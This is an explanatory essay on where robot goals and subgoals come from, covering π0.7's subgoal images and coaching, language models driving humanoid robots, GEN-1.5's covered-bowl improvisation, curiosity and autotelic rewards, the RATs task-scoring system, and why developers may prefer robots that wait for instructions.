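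A third network turns the subtask into subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see when the subtask is complete. The network is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action, though this one predicts only the subgoal images. It has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the policy. It generates new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Each set takes about 1.25 seconds on four powerful processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

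When the policy receives an image of the near future, it mostly has to work out which movement leads from the present view to that one. Ai and colleagues found that training went much faster with these images, and they included them in only a quarter of the examples. They also randomly left out other parts of the prompt so that the policy would still work if some were missing.

The researchers tested whether π0.7 could act against the patterns in its training data. In one task, the recordings showed people putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the robot had to do the opposite. In the other, they showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, and the robot had to move it from the microwave to the fridge. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors at both. Subgoal images were critical to its success in the fridge task. The world model that generated them had learned from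 robot recordings and a large amount of web data, so it could draw food in the fridge although the robot data contained no deliberate recordings of that task. The image gave the policy a target that words alone often failed to give. This is progress against the scene shortcut, but it came partly from specifying the subgoal more precisely outside the policy.

### Learning the steps from a coach

The best-known demonstration of π0.7 involved cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task Physical Intelligence hadn't collected recordings of. When a person asked the robot to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to the company's post by Ai and colleagues. It did much better when someone coached it through each step with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

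Ai and colleagues then trained the high-level policy on the coach's instructions, without anyone having to steer the arms to record new demonstrations. Across five tasks, the robot performed about as well without a coach as it had with one. The method resembles behaviour cloning at a higher level, because the network learns to predict the coach's next sentence instead of an operator's next movement. The robot can therefore work through the subgoals alone, but the coach decided what they were.

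It is unclear how new the task was. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some from a public collection called DROID, which they describe as quite different from what their robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

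Ai and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell what counts as unseen in such a large dataset. They argue that recombining familiar skills is the essence of this kind of generalisation, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a behaviour is truly new. That seems right for someone using the robot, but whether the behaviour is new matters more for the origin of subgoals, because a recording of an arm opening the drawer and then inserting something already contains the order of the steps. However, the uncoached robot didn't finish the job, so it evidently couldn't just replay that sequence. The coach contributed something the policy lacked, even if the separate movements were familiar.

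### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Another test moved a familiar task, folding laundry, to a different robot. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with a pair of light arms, but not with the UR5e, a larger and heavier industrial arm. Using two UR5e arms and the generated subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs. On average, they completed slightly more of the task, 90.9% compared with 85.6% for π0.7.

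The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience with various robots, but they had not practised before the test. Each made only three attempts, so the results are quite uncertain. A success rate of 80% in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 90%. The comparison shows that π0.7 was roughly as good as an expert on a first try, and an operator who practised for an afternoon might well do better.

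The way the robot folded is more relevant to goals than its score. People using the light arms often tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e, π0.7 approached from directly above, which suits the larger arms. Reaching the same outcome by somewhat different means is some evidence of a goal, but the new grasp has two other possible sources. π0.7 had learned other tasks from recordings of UR5e arms, in which vertical grasps may be common. The subgoal images also showed how the gripper and the cloth might look on the new robot, so part of the method may have come from the world model.

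Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unseen tasks and unseen task-robot combinations, and often above 90% for familiar ones.

### Whether a robot still needs a behaviour model

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask whether robots still need a learned VLA between a general model that plans the steps and the robot's basic skills. Their system connects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, through ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. Each skill reports whether it worked, and Astra chooses the next one.

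The robot is first instructed only to explore the kitchen, and Astra picks the places to look from. Astra then uses the robot's recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which serves as a memory of things out of sight. In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The medicine was out of view in a drawer, which Astra found from stored images. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw away a spoiled carton. In another demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw out old milk and juice.

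No person listed the steps, so Astra set more of the subgoals than SayCan's language model could, since that model had no sight or memory. But the design still depends on a list of skills that people built. So does the one in *HumanCLAW* (2026), in which a vision-language model repeatedly picks one skill from a fixed set and a separate network turns it into body movement. Two successful requests show that such a system can tidy a kitchen, but not how often it would succeed or what it would do when a job needs a movement that isn't on the list.

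A more radical option is to have the general model specify the movements itself. The website Understanding Robots reports that in Anthropic's tests in July 2026, the best general model completed only 5.5% of LIBERO attempts this way, compared with 86% for a specialised VLA. Astra, which came out in September, was much better. The testing company Robocurve found that Astra succeeded in putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Astra also briefly ranked above π0.5 on the RoboDojo benchmark.

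Astra is too slow for some tasks. It stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, whereas π0 computes a full second of movement in 73 milliseconds. A robot can't pause that long while it is pouring, or while a cup is sliding off a tray. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot, and that a robot would probably need a small local model in case its connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought it "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement.

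Newer results partly support both sides. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) tested general models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, which they controlled by writing and running code. Each model had five practice attempts per task, then made ten attempts in new scenes, and could keep its notes and programs from practice. The score gives partial credit for incomplete attempts.

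| Model | Score out of 100 | Fully successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 of 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 of 100 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect results in playing a melody on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a destination without disturbing the packages on the way. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

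The goals in these failed tasks are easy to state, and a model that can work out a chess move presumably understands "put the dish in the rack". The difficulty seems to be in handling the objects. Similarly, after SayCan's designers added skills for drawers, it planned all 21 requests involving drawers correctly but completed a third of them. The benchmark tests only general models, so it doesn't show how a VLA would do in the same scenes. Still, folding laundry is one of π0.7's stronger tasks, and for now a behaviour model looks hard to replace in jobs that need quick or delicate contact. For slower jobs with sturdy objects, HomeBody's approach may already be enough.

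Whether robots use a layered system or a single network will affect where their subgoals come from. In a layered system, people can read the instructions the planner sends to the policy and stop the robot if one is wrong. A single network may form subgoals that never appear as text.

### The paper over the bowl

Some evidence suggests that a behaviour model can come up with an intermediate step without a planner. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model the company had trained for over eight months, mostly on recordings of physical activity in homes, warehouses and factories. A person can give the model a goal by showing it one example, which goes into its 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time on average, and 83% after a little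 training on five minutes of demonstrations per task.

For one task, Generalist AI made a single small adjustment to the network, using five minutes of recordings of people putting a block in a bowl. Then someone covered the bowl with paper. The robot removed the paper, put the block in the bowl and sometimes put the paper back. None of the recordings showed a covered bowl, and the company says that, as far as it knows, the earlier training data didn't include this task either.

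Removing the paper looks like a subgoal, since the block can't go in until the paper comes off, and nobody asked for it and no separate planner generated it. But the policy could have removed the paper without representing what the removal was for. People in homes and factories constantly take lids off pans and open boxes before putting things in them. From enough recordings of this, a policy could learn that when a hand holding an object meets a covered container, the next movement is usually to uncover it. Searching the data for the exact task wouldn't rule this out, because the relevant examples might involve lids, cloths or cardboard flaps.

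Generalist AI's other observations are consistent with this explanation. Improvisation like this was more common when the model had less training on the task, and the company suggests that a lightly adapted model can draw on a broader repertoire from its earlier training. That repertoire could consist of habits or of more flexible knowledge about how to remove obstacles.

A robot could succeed with a covered bowl under any of these possibilities, so the test has to vary whether removing the paper is useful. The table compares a subgoal with two learned regularities: uncovering any covered bowl, and uncovering containers before filling them.

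| Situation | Subgoal | "Uncover covered bowls" | "Uncover before filling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block goes in the covered bowl | Removes paper | Removes paper | Removes paper |
| The block goes on a plate beside the covered bowl | Leaves paper | Removes paper | Leaves paper |
| The paper has a hole large enough for the block | Leaves paper | Removes paper | Removes paper |
| The bowl is upside down, with no paper | Turns bowl over | Doesn't turn it over | Doesn't turn it over |

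The researchers would need demonstrations with the plate for the second situation. For the fourth, they should check that the robot can turn a bowl over when asked, since otherwise it might fail only because it lacks the skill. Fifty rollouts of each situation would easily distinguish a policy that removes the paper 80% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time. They could also intervene inside the network while the arm is reaching for the paper, changing the target from the bowl to the plate. If the robot then left the paper alone, the removal would depend on the further goal.

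A policy could pass all these tests because it had learned a very large number of regularities. But if it kept choosing useful steps for obstacles unlike those in its data, Dung's standard would support attributing the subgoal to it. How the policy had learned to do this would not matter, since people also learn from experience to take lids off pans.

Robocurve reported that Claude Opus 5, a general language model that controlled the robot directly, also completed the covered-bowl task, but took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for GEN-1.5. Two very different kinds of system can therefore produce the same useful step, and the behaviour alone doesn't show how either arrived at it.

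Putting the paper back is harder to explain as a subgoal, because the block was already in the bowl. Models that Generalist AI had adapted only to put one block in one bowl also sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category, which the demonstrations didn't require. The company describes this as a tendency to organise. The robot may have been doing what people in its recordings usually do next, since people often close what they have opened and put similar things together. If its goal was instead a tidy table, it should resume sorting after someone mixes up the blocks, and stop once they are in order.

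## Could a robot learn to set goals of its own?

If a householder switches on a robot and gives it no instruction, a large behaviour model can still compute movements, because it accepts an empty line of text in place of the instruction. The robot's behaviour then depends on what people did in similar scenes in the model's training data.

### What an uninstructed policy does

Let o be what the robot observes, a its next action chunk, and g a goal that a demonstrator might have had. Without an instruction to narrow down the demonstrations, a policy that copied them perfectly would choose movements with probability

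p(a | o) = Σ p(g | o) × p(a | o, g)

The sum is over all the demonstrators' goals. p(g | o) is how often people pursued the goal g in scenes like this one, and p(a | o, g) is how often they then made the movement a. If people in kitchens like this one loaded the dishwasher 70% of the time, wiped the counter 20% and watered the plant 10%, the robot starts these tasks in the same proportions. If demonstrators watered wilting plants more often than healthy ones, the robot is also more likely to water the plant when it is wilting.

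Behaviour cloning alone can produce a robot that waters a wilting plant without being asked. But the robot only tends to do what people usually do in such a scene. It cannot prefer an outcome that no demonstrator pursued, and it would water the plant even if the householder were drying it out on purpose.

The policy also has to keep to one goal. The Toyota policies compute a new chunk every 0.8 seconds. Suppose the policy picks a goal independently for each chunk, with the plates and the counter equally likely. The chance of keeping to one goal for ten chunks is then (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, because each of the last nine picks has to match the first. The robot would spend most of its time turning back and forth between the table and the counter.

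In practice the draws aren't independent, because the robot's progress changes what it sees. Once the hand is near the plates, most recordings that match the view show people on their way to the plates. Suppose each chunk towards a goal multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. The chance that the next draw picks the same goal is then 90% after one chunk, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three, and the chance of keeping that goal for all ten chunks is about 89%. A policy with a memory of its earlier movements would have even more evidence of which goal it was pursuing.

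The LIBERO results fit this reply. On the ten Goal tasks, which all start from the same scene, the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts. Its input did not indicate which task the benchmark was scoring, so it presumably behaved the same way on all ten. In that case, the ten success rates, which add up to 98%, amount to about one completed task per attempt. That would be hard to achieve with a policy that kept switching between tasks.

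But a goal that persists in this way depends on the scene. If someone pushes the arm back to its starting position before it has touched anything, a policy without memory receives the original view again. Both goals are then equally likely again, and the robot may go to the counter instead.

### Goals in unlabelled recordings

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can infer agents' goals from recordings of their behaviour. They trained networks to predict the next actions of expert agents in a grid world and of a simulated four-legged robot. Each agent had to visit certain coloured places in a set order. The recordings contained observations and movements, but no rewards or goal labels.

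In the grid world, a probe could read from the network's activity which subgoal the agent was pursuing, and the probe's estimate became more certain as the agent moved. The researchers then trained a small set of changes to the network's activity for each subgoal. When they applied these changes in the right order, the network completed new and longer sequences of subgoals with a high success rate, without being retrained. A second network learned to find the subgoals without labels. For the four-legged robot, this second network switched between subgoals at almost exactly the same moments as the real switches.

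This is good evidence that a clone can acquire something more general than a list of movements. But when it sampled its own movements, the original network completed the new tasks only about once in a million attempts. It repeated sequences from its training data and didn't explore new combinations of subgoals. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the network almost never succeeded, which left it almost nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning that chose among whole subgoals did succeed. The researchers supplied the reward, which the agent received only after visiting all the right places in the right order. Cloning therefore provided subgoals that further training could recombine, but the researchers decided which combinations to reward. Kobayashi and colleagues warn against reading too much into results from such a controlled setting.

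In recordings of play, even the person at the controls has no assigned task. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2020), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues had people steer a robot freely among objects, then cut the recordings into short stretches. As with π0.7's subgoal images, the last image of each stretch served as the goal, whether or not the operator had meant to reach that state. A policy trained this way can pursue many goals that nobody listed, but somebody still has to give it an image of the goal to pursue.

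*Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) proposes pretraining VLAs on random movements that robots generate unsupervised, so that part of the training data involves no operator. It argues that steering a robot remotely mixes the robot's experience with a person's intentions. Recordings of random movements contain no goals, so a robot that copied them perfectly would only move at random. But they can teach a network how movements change a scene, which should make it better at reaching goals that come from elsewhere.

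### Rewarding curiosity

To prefer something that demonstrators didn't do, a robot needs another standard. One candidate is *intrinsic motivation*, a drive built into a learning system that doesn't depend on an assigned task. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, gave a simulated robot arm nothing but curiosity. A world model predicted what would happen after each movement, and the arm received a reward that grew with the error:

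reward = tanh(η × (predicted next state − actual next state)²)

η sets the scale, and the tanh keeps the reward below 1. The world model learns from the same experience, so familiar events gradually stop earning reward. If practice cuts the error for pushing a cube from 0.5 to 0.1, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, and the arm has to try something else to earn as much reward.

The robot arm made 100,000 attempts with two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. It soon began pushing the cubes about, then learned to push them up a wall, which made them easier to pick up. After about 25,000 attempts it could reliably lift a cube without using the slopes. Later it carried cubes out of the workspace, balanced them on their edges and corners, and began moving both at once. Nobody had demonstrated or specifically rewarded any of these behaviours.

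The arm lifted the cube because its reward favoured surprising movements, and lifting was surprising for a while. It would be an exaggeration to say that the arm had set itself that goal. As the reward shifted, new behaviours overwrote the old ones. Groth and colleagues recovered some of the old behaviours by saving copies of the policy during training. Used as ready-made skills for learning new tasks, these copies helped about as much as a sequence of training tasks that people had designed.

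A well-known weakness of rewarding prediction error is that a robot could watch random static on a television for ever, because it would never learn to predict the next image. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) introduces 3M-Progress, a reward that avoids this, and compares the result with a real animal. When experimenters hold a young zebrafish's head still and show it moving stripes, its swimming has no effect on what it sees. It tries to swim, gives up, and later tries again.

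The researchers' simulated swimmer first moved freely and learned a world model of how its movements normally change what it sees. They froze this model, fixed the swimmer's head and let it learn a second model of the new conditions. The mismatch ε measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, and the reward is

reward = | running average of ε − ε |

For a simplified example, let ε be 1 when the swimmer tries to swim and 0 when it rests, and let each new value make up 1% of the running average. After a long rest the average is near 0, so swimming earns almost 1. After 100 steps of swimming, the average has risen to 0.63. Another step of swimming would earn about 0.36, while stopping would earn 0.63. After about 24 steps of rest the average falls below 0.5, and swimming earns more again. (Keller and colleagues print the average with the weights the other way round, but an average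 that gave 99% of the weight to the newest value would hardly lag behind it.)

The swimmer alternated between activity and rest, whereas swimmers with four other curiosity rewards settled into constant swimming or constant stillness. Its network's activity also matched recordings from the fish's brain about as closely as one fish's recordings match another's. Hadi's account of a seminar on the work, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, points out that the fish's brain activity during this behaviour follows very few patterns, which makes the match less impressive than it sounds. A plain prediction-error reward explained about 60% of that activity without reproducing the behaviour.

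Keller and colleagues describe the swimmer's behaviour as autonomous, and the swimmer received no external reward while its head was fixed. But they chose the formula, penalised effort to encourage resting, and shaped the reward in the earlier free-swimming stage so that the swimmer would rest after regaining its position. The swimmer also chose between only two kinds of behaviour.

In a follow-up, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards. Every tenth of a second, the fly chose one of seven built-in movements, such as turning left or grooming. Nine of the rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction, so an intrinsic reward doesn't by itself guarantee varied behaviour.

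The best match to real flies came from DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"). Each fly receives a random label, and a second network predicts the label from what the fly senses. Training rewards the fly when the prediction is correct, so flies with different labels learn to behave in recognisably different ways. With ten labels, a blind prediction scores log(1/10), or about −2.3, and a certain, correct one scores 0. The fly also earns a bonus for varied movements. In the tests, each fly kept its label for 30 minutes, and some turned mostly one way. Nobody specified these tendencies, so they are a better example of new behaviour than the swimmer's alternation. However, each fly got its tendency at random, and the system did not rank one tendency above another.

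### Choosing goals to practise

Curiosity rewards an agent for what happens, without requiring it to represent an outcome in advance, whereas *autotelic* agents represent goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines them as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals, and takes the name from the Greek for "self" and "end". A typical autotelic agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, checks whether it succeeded, updates its policy and its record of what it can do, and picks again.

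The rule a robot uses to choose its goals matters a great deal. One such rule favours goals on which the robot has recently improved. Suppose that over the past week a robot's success rate stayed at 95% for reaching for a cup and 0% for stacking three cups, but rose from 40% to 55% for grasping a cup. The rule gives grasping 15 points and the other two goals 0, so the robot practises grasping until it stops improving, then switches to another goal. According to *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022), such a rule lets agents build their own curriculum, from easy goals to harder ones, until they have mastered every achievable goal.

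*tinyDSM* (2026) uses a rule of this sort on a tiny robot. The robot's motivation to practise a skill is the product of how new the skill is, how fast the robot is improving at it and how hard it is. The paper describes the robot's goals as self-generated, but the robot picks from its own stored map of skills, which is closer to selecting goals than to generating them.

### Language models that propose tasks

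A language model can propose tasks that aren't on a list. Google DeepMind's AutoRT used one to suggest tasks for a fleet of office robots, subject to written safety rules. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) presents SOAR, in which vision-language models direct a robot's practice and judge the results. One network turns each instruction into an image of the desired scene, and the robot's policy learns to reproduce that scene. People don't have to label the robot's attempts. The project collected about 30,500 attempts in five tabletop settings.

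Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, give the clearest test of whether choosing tasks well makes a difference. Their system, RATs, has a language model look at a simulated scene and suggest things to try. It then scores each suggestion:

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

r is a cautious estimate of how often the skills that the task requires have worked so far. The second factor is 1 when r is 0.5 and 0 when success or failure is certain. Novelty is the average of 1/√(N + 1) over the combinations of object and skill in the task, where N is the number of times the robot has tried that combination. Here are three invented suggestions with one combination each.

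| Suggestion | Earlier tries | r | Novelty | 4r(1 − r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | 24 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Pull open the drawer | 8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pour from the bottle | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The system chooses pouring by a narrow margin, although it has rarely succeeded at pouring from anything. After one attempt, pouring's novelty falls to 0.71 and its score to about 0.25, so the system chooses the drawer next if nothing else changes.

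RATs is a program-writing agent, not a behaviour model. Its programs call ready-made functions for seeing and moving. It checks each step and saves programs that worked as new skills. After 50 rounds of play, it completed 43.8% of attempts at unfamiliar LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 23.2% for a simpler program-writing agent that hadn't played. Play may not explain the whole difference, because RATs also plans and checks its work better than the simpler agent. A further comparison separates the two effects.

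| Tasks practised beforehand | Simpler agent | Full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random ones | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Ones with the best scores | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Play therefore accounts for 8 or 9 of the roughly 20 percentage points. Random practice helped very little, so the choice of tasks seems to matter. This evidence is stronger for the simpler agent, which made 600 attempts in each condition, than for the full system, which made 300. On a real robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 attempts when it used skills from simulated play, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

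The same approach can improve a cloned policy. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a robot that chooses what to practise next based on how its table currently looks, so nobody has to put the objects back after each attempt. The system leaves π0.5 unchanged and learns a correction to its movements. Success on eight real tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, with people judging the results independently.

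A robot can learn new behaviour through practice without setting its own goals. When Amin and colleagues trained π∗0.6 from experience, they started from a task that people had picked. The robots in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, 2025) also practised tasks they were given. As in π∗0.6, a network estimated the steps remaining until success, but in this study it also judged whether an attempt had succeeded. The robots acquired skills well beyond those in the demonstrations.

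In all these systems, people either decided what makes a task worth practising or chose the model that would decide. *Environment Exploration and Autonomous Adaptation in Embodied Agents* (Zhao, 2025) describes a system that leaves slightly more to the machine. It proposes a task, searches for a reward function that will teach it, and adds the resulting skill to a collection. But this process still runs because a researcher wanted a robot with more skills.

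### Scoring predicted outcomes

Another way to give a robot goals is to write down a score for outcomes and let it search for movements that lead to a good one. The robot considers several plans, uses a world model to predict the result of each, and begins the plan with the lowest cost. It then looks again and repeats the search. For a table with six plates, the cost might be

cost = plates left on the table + 10 × chance of a breakage + 0.1 × minutes taken

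| Plan | Plates left | Chance of a breakage | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 0% | 0 | 6.0 |
| Carry all six at once | 0 | 30% | 2 | 3.2 |
| Make three trips | 0 | 2% | 6 | 0.8 |

The robot makes three trips. Unlike a cloned policy, it compares predicted outcomes with a standard that a person can read and change. If someone sets the penalty for each minute to 1, the total penalties for the last two plans become 5.0 and 6.2, and the robot carries all the plates at once.

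Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mostly on video, gets its goal from a person, as an image of the desired scene. It predicts how candidate movements would change the current scene, and the robot makes the movement that should bring the scene closest to the image. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose ideas led to the model, proposes a machine that would minimise a broader set of penalties, including permanent ones that its designers would build in as basic drives. With several penalties always in force, such a machine could arrive at goals that nobody had named. For example, if a dying plant added to the penalties, the machine might decide to water it.

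The main risk is a wrong prediction. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of breaking something while carrying all six plates at 2%, the cost of that plan falls to 0.4 and the robot chooses it. The more plans the robot considers, the more likely it is that an error of this kind determines which plan looks best. Kobayashi and colleagues note that LeCun's proposal also leaves open how a machine should learn to split a task into subgoals. Their experiments suggest that a network trained to copy actions could help with this, so combining cloning with explicit objectives may work better than using either alone.

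### Whether the goals are still the designer's

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) objects that in curious and autotelic agents "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". The swimmer's reward and the RATs score both fit this description. On this view, the robot that tries pouring from a bottle is only pursuing its designers' goal of trying things that are new and not too hard.

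The usual reply is that people didn't choose their basic drives either, just as the hired cleaner didn't choose her need to eat. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature sets no reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced whatever preferences they have. People also take many of their goals from one another. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe research on "goal contagion", in which people adopt a goal after seeing someone else pursue it. A child who decides to become a doctor after watching her aunt at work has a goal of her own, even though she got it by something like imitation.

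Suppose two robots have identical reward formulas, but an engineer wrote one and the other arose from a corrupted file. They would behave in exactly the same way, and it would be odd to call only the second one autonomous. (Philosophers who think that an agent's history matters could disagree, though a corrupted file is hardly the history they have in mind.)

People also differ from these robots in that what they find rewarding changes with the goals they adopt. Molinaro and Collins doubt that evolution can directly explain how varied human rewards are, since people work hard at sudoku puzzles and races that do nothing for their survival. In experiments, people can immediately value a neutral outcome because it serves their current goal, and then learn from it as they would from a reward. In the curiosity experiments and in RATs, the robot's goals or behaviour changed, but the formula used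 to score them stayed as the researchers had written it. A robot would be more like a person in this respect if it came to care about pouring for its own sake and kept practising after its score depended on other tasks.

A system might also set its own goals without the scoring formula. *Is this machine playing?* sets out to test whether language-model agents start activities of their own in an unfamiliar simulated world when no part of the system tells them to propose tasks. If they do, the tendency presumably comes from text in which people describe what they do in their free time. The agents would then still be imitating people, but with a much wider range of human goals to draw on than a set of kitchen recordings offers.

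### Why developers may want robots that wait

Developers sometimes treat unrequested behaviour as a fault. Barreiros and colleagues kept the motionless openings in their pretraining data because a model trained without them started more unrequested tasks. Zhang and colleagues let their system choose its own tasks during play, but switched off the part that proposes tasks when they tested the system on assigned ones. Both teams wanted a robot with broad skills that would do what someone asked.

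A robot that practises in a real kitchen wears out its joints, uses electricity, gets in people's way and drops things. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measures the physical toll of letting a robot practise without anyone resetting the scene. Balancing cubes on their corners did no harm in Groth and colleagues' simulation, but a curious robot in a real kitchen might practise with wine glasses and break them. Developers can avoid some of these problems by having the robot practise in simulation, but it can then learn only from the objects and physics that the simulation includes.

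A robot that waits for instructions is also easier to check. If someone asks it to put the plates in the dishwasher and it puts them in the bin, it has failed. If nobody asked for anything, the householder has to guess whether a plate in the bin is a mistake, an experiment or the result of an odd goal. A manufacturer would have the same difficulty testing a robot that sets its own goals before selling it, because there would be no list of tasks to score it against.

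Waiting for instructions can also cause harm, because the robot will walk past a pan that is starting to burn. As a compromise, the robot could propose goals and ask before pursuing them. A language model could detect the wilting plant and suggest watering it, and a cloned policy could water it once the householder agreed. But few people would want to answer twenty such questions a day, so developers would still have to decide which goals the robot could pursue without asking.
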